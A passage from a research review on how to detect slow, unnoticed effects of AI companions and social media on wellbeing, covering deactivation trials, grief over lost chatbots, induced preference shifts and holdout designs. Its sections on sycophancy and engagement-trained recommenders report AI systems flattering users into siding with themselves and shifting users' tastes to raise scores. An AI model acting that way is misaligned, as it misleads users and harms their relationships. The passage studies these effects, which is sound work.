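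Mood ratings can drift too, but researchers can partly correct for this by comparing each person's mood with friends to their mood at work or alone. If the sycophantic AI had made people rate all their feelings more strictly, every rating would drop by the same amount, and the difference between settings would stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in overall mood between the groups, but mood with friends could still have been lower, because most people spend only a small part of the week with friends.

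When friends report on a participant, their standards also drift, but the researchers didn't give them an AI. Their drift should be about the same in both groups and cancel, as long as the friends don't know which AI the participant was using. Counts, such as the number of dinners with friends, also avoid the problem. Random assignment works nearly as well for these outcomes as researchers hope it will for participants' ratings of themselves.

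The extra measures would make a trial more expensive. If ratings of the vignette vary as much as ratings of satisfaction and are unrelated to them, subtracting one from the other makes the result about 1.4 times as uncertain. In a trial the size of Ibrahim and colleagues', a loss of 0.19 points would then probably no longer be statistically significant, even if all of it were real. Averaging the ratings of several vignettes would reduce the added noise and cost less than recruiting twice as many people.

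## Does taking the AI away show what users had stopped noticing?

If the companion user never noticed her wellbeing falling, asking her to rate last year again will not reveal the loss. A trial that introduces new users to a product would have to last as long as the harm takes to build up. Researchers can avoid both problems with a deactivation experiment, which compares existing users who stop using the product for a while with others who continue.

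### Turning a slow loss into a sudden change

In the adaptation model, the user whose circumstances got worse by 1 point a month for a year still answers 6, and her wellbeing is only down from 60 to 58. But her reference point has dropped by about 10. If she stops using the app and her old evenings with friends come back at once, her life will be 10 points better than what she had come to treat as normal. Her wellbeing will jump from 58 to about 70, and she will answer 7. She can hardly miss this change, though each of the twelve monthly declines was too small to notice.

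The jump would fade. If she adapted at the same speed, she would be about 7 points above her usual level after two weeks and little more than 1 point above it after three months. A short experiment would measure most of the jump.

Random assignment also balances drift from before the experiment. If a year with the app made users more lenient in their ratings, it did so in both groups, so the effect cancels when researchers compare them. Only rescaling caused by the break itself can still bias the result.

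Taking the AI away can reveal benefits as well as harms, because people adapt to both. If the app had been giving her comfort that she no longer noticed, she would miss it. But the method can fail to detect either kind of effect. A user who has become desensitised may hardly react to a change, and friends who stopped inviting her months ago will not all ring in the first fortnight.

### Giving up Facebook, Instagram and mobile internet

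Economists developed the method to study social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching TV alone. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 SD, in results covering 1,637 people.

After a month without Facebook, participants in the experiment used it much less than before and put a lower value on it. This comes close to showing that they had stopped noticing something, because they could have worked out beforehand what Facebook was worth to them, but gave a different answer after the break. They may also just have lost the habit.

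Two of the same economists then helped run a far larger study with Meta. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, a working paper that a journal published in 2026, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Both groups were therefore in a study about quitting, which makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hope to hear.

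At the end, people said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Quitting Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 SD, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes. On average, the effects are as large as if 3.8% of people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

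The control groups' mood got worse by 0.07 to 0.09 SD as the election approached. If the researchers had only compared people before and after quitting Facebook, they would probably have concluded that quitting did nothing. They also tried the methods most social media studies rely on, comparing heavier users with lighter ones and following the same people over time. Both gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign. This is a good reason for caution about the panel studies of AI companions.

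Participants mostly replaced their feeds with other apps rather than time with friends. Tracking software on some of their phones showed that people who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined. People who quit Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. So the trial measured the difference between using Instagram and using those other apps.

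Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked 467 iPhone users to block all mobile internet for two weeks while keeping calls and texts, though they could still go online on other devices. One group did this in the first two weeks and the other in the next two, so each person served as a control for part of the study. On a 7-point index, average wellbeing rose from 4.65 to 5.05 in the first group and from 4.45 to 4.54 in the group still waiting. The difference of 0.31 points is roughly 0.27 SD. The paper's main figure is 0.45 SD, but it ignores the waiting group and divides by the standard deviation of people's changes, which is smaller than that of their scores.

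When Castelo and colleagues texted participants four times a week to ask how they felt, mood rose slowly during the block, by 0.05 points per text on a 10-point scale. The adaptation model instead predicts that a gain is largest at the start. Participants also reported spending more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors. We would expect this pattern if people were gradually rebuilding their daily lives, but not if they were only noticing the contrast with life before the block.

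The trial also contains a small case of drift. To test sustained attention, the researchers had people press a key whenever a picture of a city appeared and hold back for mountains. Only the people who blocked the internet improved. Yet the control group, who were still waiting, also said their attention lapsed less often than before (3.33 compared with 3.55 on a 6-point scale). Their screen time had dropped by 14 minutes a day, which may have helped a little, but their test performance didn't improve. Without the control group, researchers would have credited that change in self-reports to the block.

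Only 119 of the 467 people kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, and 83% had already been keen to cut down on their phone use. Participants knew what the study was about, and some may have reported the benefits they expected.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to AI between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and ended up with 625, all of whom used it for at least 15 minutes a day, had had an account for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of them to stop using AI for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

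A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device, so it would detect ChatGPT use on a phone. Researchers would learn about other assistants used on a phone only if participants admitted it. Participants filled in five surveys, answered brief daily questions in between, and completed one more survey two weeks after the break.

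Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection. If AI affects the social lives of people like this, it probably does so by displacing things they would otherwise have done with others, rather than through attachment to a chatbot.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 SD), met people in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt they had more social support (0.10 SD). In the daily surveys they reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened over time. They did not clearly spend more time socialising over the two weeks as a whole, although that gap also widened. Time spent working did not change.

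The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, either during the break or afterwards. Asking users only how happy they felt would not have shown that anything had improved.

Two weeks after the break, 442 people answered again. Those who had stopped for two weeks were now 0.16 SD less lonely than the others. The benefit had lasted, which matters more than whether it had grown. This figure is larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error are wide enough for both to reflect the same effect.

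The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts, but it was unrelated to how much time they spent with AI each day. We would expect the first finding if AI gradually weakens people's social lives and they get used to it, because longer-term users would have more to recover. But the researchers did not randomly assign account age, and people who signed up early may differ in many ways from those who joined more recently. The lack of a link with daily use also counts against this explanation, since heavier users should have lost more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, which would make years of use matter more than daily time. With only one study, the pattern could also be due to chance.

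### Did they notice?

At the end, the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. In 42.3% of the answers, people reported little or no change, in 41.5% they described an improvement, and in 8.8% they described a mixed or worse social life.

In 7.7% of the answers, people mentioned turning to others for something they would normally have asked an AI, such as asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Few people would think of getting a recipe from a chatbot as losing touch with their family, so someone could easily miss a long series of such losses of contact.

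The 42.3% who wrote that nothing had changed may have had no change in their social lives, or may not have noticed one. The average rise in contact is compatible with both. Researchers could find out which by checking this group's daily reports. If these users had also been meeting more people than the control group, this would be direct evidence of a change that users can't report when asked about it in general terms.

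Researchers could also ask people after a break to re-rate the month before it. If the companion user rated that month 6 at the time and 5 after two weeks without the app, she may have realised what she had been missing that month. But as with any then-test, she may also have lowered her rating because she assumed a break must have done her good.

### Other explanations for the fall in loneliness

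Everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it leaves out the people who value AI most, probably including many who depend on it. The Facebook and Instagram trials had a similar problem, since fewer than 1% of the people Allcott and colleagues invited finished the study. Someone who would refuse $400 to give up a companion app might gain much more or much less from a break than these volunteers did.

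Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has just been paid $80 to avoid AI has some reason to think that avoiding it was good for her. But participants reported being less lonely, not happier, and if they had simply wanted to give the researchers good news, they would probably have reported both.

At the follow-up, people from the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did (0.43 SD less). Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the recorded difference was only about a quarter as large and could easily have been due to chance. The records are noisy and leave out other assistants, so the self-reports may still be right. But if people overstated how much their habits had changed, they may also have overstated how much their loneliness had changed.

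In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the experiment's final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group, who had less money at stake. For every 100 people who finished in the two-week group, roughly 13 or 14 similar people are therefore missing from the control group. To produce a difference of 0.10 SD by themselves, those missing people would have to have become about 0.7 SD less lonely than the control participants who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could account for part of the effect. The researchers adjusted for dropout in a separate analysis and got estimates of similar size.

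A break can also reset people's standards. If talking to an AI makes people expect more from human company, as Ibrahim and colleagues suspect, two weeks without it could make them expect less again. The companion user would then find the same friends good enough and call herself less lonely, without seeing any more of them. A small change in people's answers could produce an effect of 0.10 SD. If loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 with an SD of 0.6, that effect is 0.06 points, which is what researchers would see if six people in a hundred answered every question one step lower.

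The effect was still there two weeks later, which counts slightly against this explanation, because people were using AI again by then and their standards could have gone back up. Nobody knows how quickly that would happen.

### Why it helps to count people

The study's best protection against this problem is that the researchers also asked participants how many people they had interacted with. As with a count of dinners, the correct answer doesn't depend on how strictly the companion user judges her social life or on whether she has become used to seeing more people.

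A count can still be wrong. After a week of paying attention to her social life, she might start counting the cashier, and someone who wants to please the researchers can exaggerate a number as easily as a rating. Phone records or reports from friends would help with both problems. More contact also doesn't necessarily mean a better life, so researchers need evidence connecting the two.

Zhao and colleagues looked for such a connection and estimated that the extra time people spent socialising in the first week accounted for a 0.025 SD fall in loneliness by the end, while greater satisfaction with their social lives accounted for 0.054 SD. The second figure is larger but more doubtful, because satisfaction and loneliness are both ratings, and a change in people's standards could have shifted both. Neither figure comes from random assignment, because the researchers couldn't control how much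 people saw their friends.

Overall, the evidence that people had more contact with others during the break is stronger than the evidence that they felt less lonely because of it. Measuring contact is also more useful for detecting slow change. If AI had been replacing a few conversations a week for years, users might well have got used to the loss, but the conversations would come back when the AI was taken away.

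### Grief for a chatbot

Companies have also imposed much harsher withdrawals on users, without intending them as experiments. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, and companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because users were posting more overall. But the share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had barely changed over the same weeks in 2022. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, the company let existing users restore their old companions.

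The same team also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever. Their expected mourning was 64 out of 100 for their Replika, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They didn't expect losing their Replika to disappoint them any more than losing their favourite app, so the mourning scores seem to reflect something more specific than annoyance at losing a good product. However, the participants came from Replika's official forums and are probably more devoted than most users.

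Users of general assistants can react similarly. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, then temporarily brought the old model back for paying customers after a strong backlash. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who described the change as losing a friend, and one who credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika's update led to more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than the switch to GPT-5. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show distress and to want the old version back.

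Such distress shows only that people were attached to the product, not that it was good for them. In this invented example, two women lose the same app on the same day.

| Wellbeing from 0 to 100 | The app was bad for her | The app was good for her |
|---|---|---|
| Usual level with the app | 56 | 56 |
| First week after losing it | 45 | 45 |
| Six months after losing it | 60 | 50 |

Both users' scores drop by 11 points, and both users could write the same heartbroken post. To learn whether the app was good for them, researchers need to compare the first row with the last, because the drop in between doesn't show this. People can miss something even if they had come to want it more than they enjoyed it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants with a warmer AI were sadder to part from it, although it had not measurably improved their wellbeing.

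Grief over losing a model isn't evidence that it did harm, either. People grieve for good friends as well as bad ones, and the user who credited GPT-4o with saving them may be right. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests over GPT-4o as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. Even if that's correct, the old model could have been helping some of the people who protested.

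How much people suffer also depends on how the relationship ends. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending access to a companion isn't harmful in itself but becomes traumatic when companies cut people off without preparing them. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, questioned 58 of its users in the days before and after. Most experienced the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by recreating their companion on another platform. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University. If a gentler ending would have caused less distress, the distress can't measure what the app had done for people in the previous year.

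A two-week deactivation experiment with devoted companion users might therefore measure them in the middle row of the table and lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the app was good for both women. Zhao and colleagues' study was less exposed to this problem because most of its participants used AI for work and knew they would get it back.

### Stopping is not starting in reverse

Suppose the companion user's wellbeing was 60 before she had the app and is 50 now. She stops using it for two weeks, and her wellbeing rises to 53. The experiment correctly measures the effect of two weeks without the app, which is 3 points, but the app has lowered her wellbeing by 10. The other 7 points don't return in two weeks because some of her friends have found other people to have dinner with, and she is out of practice at asking.

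Taking the AI away could also overstate its harm. Two weeks off can feel like a holiday, and some of the improvement may come from any change in routine.

The world around her has changed as well. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook, most of their friends were still on it. If everyone had left together, there might have been more to do offline, and the benefit might have been larger. Similarly, a worker who gives up AI alone might struggle to keep up with colleagues who still use it, although she would not have struggled before any of them had it.

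Facebook allows a rough comparison between the effects of starting and stopping, because it spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues cite a study that used the staggered dates to estimate that access to Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, about 40% more than the 0.060 SD that adults gained by quitting in 2020. The similarity is encouraging, but it may be a coincidence, because early Facebook had no news feed and the students were much younger than most of the people who quit in 2020.

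### Longer and repeated breaks

A longer break would let researchers tell a temporary contrast from a lasting improvement. If the companion user feels wonderful in week 2 and ordinary in month 4, but still has dinner with her friends twice as often as she used to, she has probably adapted to a better life. If the dinners have stopped too, she has returned to her old habits. If she felt terrible in week 2 and fine in month 4, the early distress was withdrawal. The follow-up by Zhao and colleagues can't separate these cases because participants had been free to use AI again for two weeks.

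Few people would agree to give up AI for a months-long study, but more might agree to use it less. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which people spent a week without their smartphones, used them for an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. Both kinds of restriction improved life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down.

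Governments sometimes impose permanent withdrawals that no researcher could pay for. Sixth Tone reported that new Chinese rules in July 2026 banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Alibaba's Qwen shut its companion features the same day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users until October to move their characters to a sister app. Researchers who were already surveying both sets of users could have compared people who lost their companions in July with people who still had theirs, much as the economists did with Facebook's arrival at colleges. The comparison would be imperfect because Doubao's users knew a change was coming.

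Repeating the break would also help. If the companion user's contact with friends rises each time she stops and falls when she starts again, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The second break is also less of a novelty than the first.

Researchers could test directly for slow harm by varying when people take breaks. They would recruit people who had just started using an AI companion and randomly assign them to take their first two-week break after 1, 6 or 12 months, with a comparison group at each point that kept using it. If the product displaces a little more of people's social lives every month, those who stop after a year should gain more social contact than those who stop after a month, as long as the loss is still reversible. Participants would not need to have noticed the loss themselves. Zhao and colleagues found only that loneliness fell further among people with older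 accounts, but those early adopters may have differed from later users to begin with. Random assignment would rule out that explanation.

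## Can users' approval be trusted when the system changes what they want?

A deactivation experiment measures how a product has affected its users, but companies also use people's reactions to shape the product. Recommender systems rank posts by what each user will probably click on, watch or reply to, and developers train assistants partly on which answers people rate highly. If the companion user's approval drifts, the app may therefore change in response.

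A user's approval can mislead even if she reports it perfectly. Suppose she rates an app 9 out of 10, remembers everything correctly and uses the scale as she always has. She does like it that much, but she may like it because a year with the app has changed what she wants from an evening. Corrections for memory or scale use would not detect this, because her answer contains no such error.

### Two ways to raise a score

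Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it predicts better or because its users become easier to predict. Some users may leave because the content puts them off, and those who stay may develop a stronger taste for whatever they keep seeing. Training a system on human feedback can have the same effect, since people may come to prefer things that are easier for the system to provide. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score.

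The team used a simulated news site to test whether the training method would increase changes in users' interests. Some change was inevitable because the simulation made users more interested in a topic whenever they saw an article on it. In one version, a single recommender learned in the ordinary way. In the other, 20 recommenders ran side by side, and every ten steps copies of the most accurate fifth replaced the least accurate fifth. The second method made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, the second method changed users' interests more only when accuracy was above about 60%.

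Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the recommenders between separate groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit later from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the news site. The simulation shows that a change in training can make the problem worse while the official measure of success stays the same. It can't show how often this happens on real platforms.

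### A two-month example

Suppose that each evening the companion app suggests either ringing a friend or staying in to chat with it, and the user scores the suggestion from 0 to 10. In the first month, she would give friends a 6 and chatting a 4. If the app keeps suggesting friends, her tastes stay the same. If it keeps suggesting a chat, she comes to like chatting, and by the second month she would give it a 9 and friends a 2. If the app made suggestions at random, she would end up giving each a 5.

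| How we judge the two months | Friends both months | Chat both months |
|---|---|---|
| By her score at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| By her first-month preferences | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| By her preferences under random suggestions | 6 + 5 = 11 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Sum of the three | 35 | 30 |

A system that maximises only this month's score would start with friends, because 6 is more than 4. A system that maximises the two-month total would suggest chatting, because 13 is more than 12. A satisfaction survey at the end would also favour chatting, by 9 to 6.

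The other rows follow a proposal in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). Before releasing a new recommender, developers would estimate its induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users want that the system itself causes.

The researchers start from records of what an existing system showed people and what those people chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule linking preferences to choices, roughly that people are more likely to pick what they value more. They then train a model to estimate each user's next preferences, and check the model by how well its estimates predict the user's actual next choice. To test a new recommender, they have the recommender make suggestions to the model, record the simulated choice, add it to the history and repeat.

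The researchers compare the estimated preferences with two baselines: what users wanted at the start, and what they would have come to want with random recommendations, which roughly stand in for having no recommender. They train the new system on the sum of all three rows, so it loses points for serving tastes that users wouldn't otherwise have had. In the example, it would suggest friends.

In their simulation, a recommender trained only on long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' preferences at the time, but −0.08 by their initial preferences. The penalised version scored 5.28 and 6.21, giving up about 30% of the engagement but serving users' original tastes far better. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences increased engagement, and real people may be harder to shift or to model. When the researchers used their estimated model to evaluate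 the unpenalised recommender, it scored 1.28 by initial preferences instead of −0.08. The estimate therefore understated the harm, though it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

A harder problem is that the penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If we swap the labels in the table, the user in the first month is a recluse who prefers chatting, and the penalty rules out a system that gets her to enjoy her friends again. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they don't want systems that try to stop people's preferences from changing. The penalty works best as a warning that developers should look more closely. Deciding whether the new preference is worse takes the kind of argument philosophers have about adaptive preferences.

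### The case for asking users anyway

Users know things that nobody else does. The app's logs may record that the companion user chatted for forty minutes on both Monday and Tuesday, but only she knows that Monday's chat calmed her down before a job interview and that Tuesday's was a way of avoiding her sister. If a company ignores what she says about this, it will probably rely on what she clicks, which is usually a worse guide to her wellbeing.

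In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a bowl of potato chips to explain why people's choices may not show what they want. A guest at a party eats nearly all the chips, so the host refills the bowl, but the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. In their model, an impulsive part of the user sometimes moves on to the next item before the more thoughtful part can decide to stop, and only the thoughtful part's preferences count as what the user really wants.

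Suppose she wants to watch five videos on average. Each of those is worth 3 points to her, and every video she watches takes time that would have been worth 1 point to her elsewhere. If p is the chance that the impulsive part takes over after a video, she will watch p/(1 − p) extra videos on average, which take up her time and give her nothing.

| p | Videos watched if she visits | Net benefit to her |
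|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 15 − 9 = 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 15 − 14 = 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 15 − 24 = −9 |

As a platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, the company will see a user's engagement rise from 5 to 9 to 14. At the next step, the user realises that her visits leave her worse off and deletes her account, with no earlier drop in engagement.

Engagement is sometimes a good guide to what benefits users. If a platform offered videos so useful that a user wanted to watch ten of them, she would watch more and be better off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit if no content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it is about equally valuable. To help find out whether engagement tracks benefit on its platform, a company can survey people about how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long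 they did, or check whether longer visits get better ratings. Companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the surveys to interpret the clicks.

Asking users what they want corrects for impulsiveness, but it assumes that their considered preferences stay fixed. If a year on the platform makes a user want 14 videos, she will say that she wanted 14 and watched 14, and her answers will show no regret. Such surveys can show that people are overusing a product by their present standards, but not that the product has changed those standards.

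Surveys find a gap between what people click on and what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person first, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

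Twitter users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better overall (0.06 SD), and they liked its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would have missed that users liked the political tweets less.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what people would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. Those feeds were less angry and less partisan, but they were less partisan mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. There were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the result may not hold for a full-sized feed. Still, it suggests that people can sincerely approve of something that isn't good for their relations with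 others.

Over the years, Twitter's algorithm had influenced which accounts people followed, so it had also shaped the supposedly neutral list of latest tweets used for comparison. A single survey in 2023 could not show what these users would have wanted without the algorithm.

### People like being told they are right

Assistants that flatter their users are a good test of whether approval can be trusted, because the benefit is immediate and much of the harm may come later or fall on someone else. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

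The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. People who talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the experiments with invented conflicts, participants wrote to the other person. Half of those who read a sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

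If a developer trained the next model on these ratings, the training would favour the sycophantic version. The friend on the other side of the conflict doesn't rate the conversation. Users often described the flattering AI as objective or fair, so they may not have realised they needed to allow for flattery. People who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as strongly.

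But the size of these effects depends on an unusual comparison. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from people's dislike of an AI instructed to find fault with them. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions after only one conversation. Their results show that approval can reward advice that may damage a relationship, but not that months of flattery change what people want from advice, although Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial gives some reason to suspect it.

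### When everyone has changed together

A researcher can compare the companion user with someone who has never used the app, but this becomes impossible once nearly everyone uses it. Even people who don't use it live among people who do, so their evenings and their idea of a normal social life change too.

Suppose wellbeing would be 60 if nobody had companion apps. Once everyone has one, friends go out less and wellbeing falls to 55. If one person gives up her app while her friends keep theirs, her wellbeing falls to 50 because they still stay home. People also come to see a quiet week as normal, so everyone rates the same life half a point higher than before.

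| | Nobody uses the app | Everyone uses it | Everyone but her uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Rating | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

National surveys would show no change, since the average rating is still 6. A trial that took the app away from randomly chosen individuals would compare the last two columns and find that the app makes people better off. That would correctly answer whether a user should keep the app while everyone else does, but the app has still left everybody 5 points worse off.

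Some real products seem to work like this. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that some would receive a real offer based on what they said.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
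|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others on campus were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone on campus to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The first row shows that users value both apps, but the last shows that they would on average pay to get rid of them. Of the Instagram users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that the two apps improve welfare by the standard measure but reduce it once harm to non-users is included.

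The direction of the result is more certain than the amounts. Students would pay four times as much to remove TikTok from campus as to remove Instagram, but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with 57% for Instagram. The students may have been valuing a quiet month before exams. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app, so they weren't simply objecting to technology in general.

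This is also evidence in favour of asking users. They could see that the apps had trapped them, and they said so when asked about everybody quitting. The usual questions cover only their own use, such as whether they like the app or would give it up. But students who have never known a campus without Instagram have to imagine one, and people who have stopped noticing a loss would probably undervalue getting it back.

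### Using a gradual launch

If communities get a product at different times, researchers can compare communities instead of individuals. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) did this in *Social Media and Mental Health*, which studies Facebook's spread through colleges. They combined the launch dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national student health survey. They then compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not.

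The estimate of 0.085 SD includes the effects of other people's use, because nearly all of a student's friends joined at about the same time. An experiment on individuals in isolation leaves those effects out. Students who lived off campus and might have felt excluded from social life seemed to suffer more.

The harm also grew over time. In spring 2006, a first-year student at Harvard, where Facebook started, had spent one semester at college with access to it, while a final-year student had spent more than three. Using such differences, the team estimated that five semesters of Facebook made students about 32% more likely to have a diagnosis of depression and about 50% more likely to be in therapy for it. A study lasting a few weeks would have measured only the early effects.

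A launch that reaches a whole college can still change how its students answer surveys. Braghieri and colleagues considered whether Facebook had only made students more willing to admit to poor mental health. If so, fewer students should have skipped the sensitive questions, and more should have reported other stigmatised experiences, such as sexual assault or illegal drug use. Neither happened. This makes greater openness an unlikely explanation, but students could also have become stricter about what counts as feeling fine. The answers about diagnoses and treatment are more convincing because they concern facts, such as whether someone takes antidepressants, although a person's standards can affect whether she sees a doctor.

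The method stops working once every community has the product. It also measures the effects of the product as it was at launch. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, the service these students joined had no general photo sharing. A chatbot can change just as much in two years.

### What a company could do

Outsiders have to wait for a gradual launch, but a company can create one. It could release a new companion feature in randomly chosen towns or colleges first and hold it back elsewhere for a year. This would preserve a comparison group of people whose friends also lack the feature.

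For changes that mainly affect the individual user, a long-term holdout group is simpler. The company keeps a small random share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. Twitter's tests of its algorithm show that companies can run such comparisons, but the result Milli and colleagues cite is about time spent. A company could also ask both groups how many friends they had seen. It could contact people who had closed their accounts too, since the averages would otherwise leave them out.

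Holdout groups could also show whether a product had changed people's tastes. After a year, the company would ask both groups to try both versions and rate them. The results might look like this.

| | Rating of the old version | Rating of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who spent the year with the old version | 7 | 6 |
| Users who spent the year with the new version | 5 | 8 |

People who spent the year with the old version preferred it to the new one. A company that asked people only about their own version would miss this. It would see an average rating of 8 for the new version and 7 for the old, and call the new one an improvement. Since the company assigned the versions at random, the year of use must have caused the difference in taste. The new version may have taught its users to appreciate something good, or it may have lowered their expectations of the alternatives. To find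 out which, the company would need records of users' sleep, friendships or work as well as their ratings.

Delayed ratings would help with flattery in particular. If an AI tells a man he was right to shout at his brother, he will probably rate the conversation highly that evening. The company could ask him a month later, when he knows whether his brother is still speaking to him, if he is glad he took the advice, and train its models on that answer instead. If he has been talking to the same AI all month, his later answer may have drifted too, so some users should get a different version of the AI, or a break from it, before they answer.

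Companies have already done some of the difficult parts. OpenAI linked survey answers to conversation logs for Phang and colleagues' study, and Meta helped economists pay thousands of people to leave its platforms. A year-long holdout would cost more, mainly because the company would have to keep an old version running and, if the new one is more compelling, accept lower engagement from the users who don't get it. The company might also learn that its most popular change had made people worse off. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will fix sycophancy, since users prefer it, and they want regulators to require tests of a model's behaviour before release. Such tests could catch an AI that flatters people from the first day, but they can't measure how a year of use affects people, so regulators who care about slow harm would also have to ask for the holdout results.

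## How long and how large must a study be to see slow change?

Most trials of AI and wellbeing have lasted between one and four weeks. If a product harms people a little more each month, such a trial ends before there is much harm to find. Two research teams have followed people for about a year, but neither assigned anyone to use or avoid a chatbot, which limits what they can conclude about causes.

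### Following people for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times, at four-month intervals. Each time, people reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example for company or for advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt in that time (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). In each survey, 26% to 30% reported some social use.

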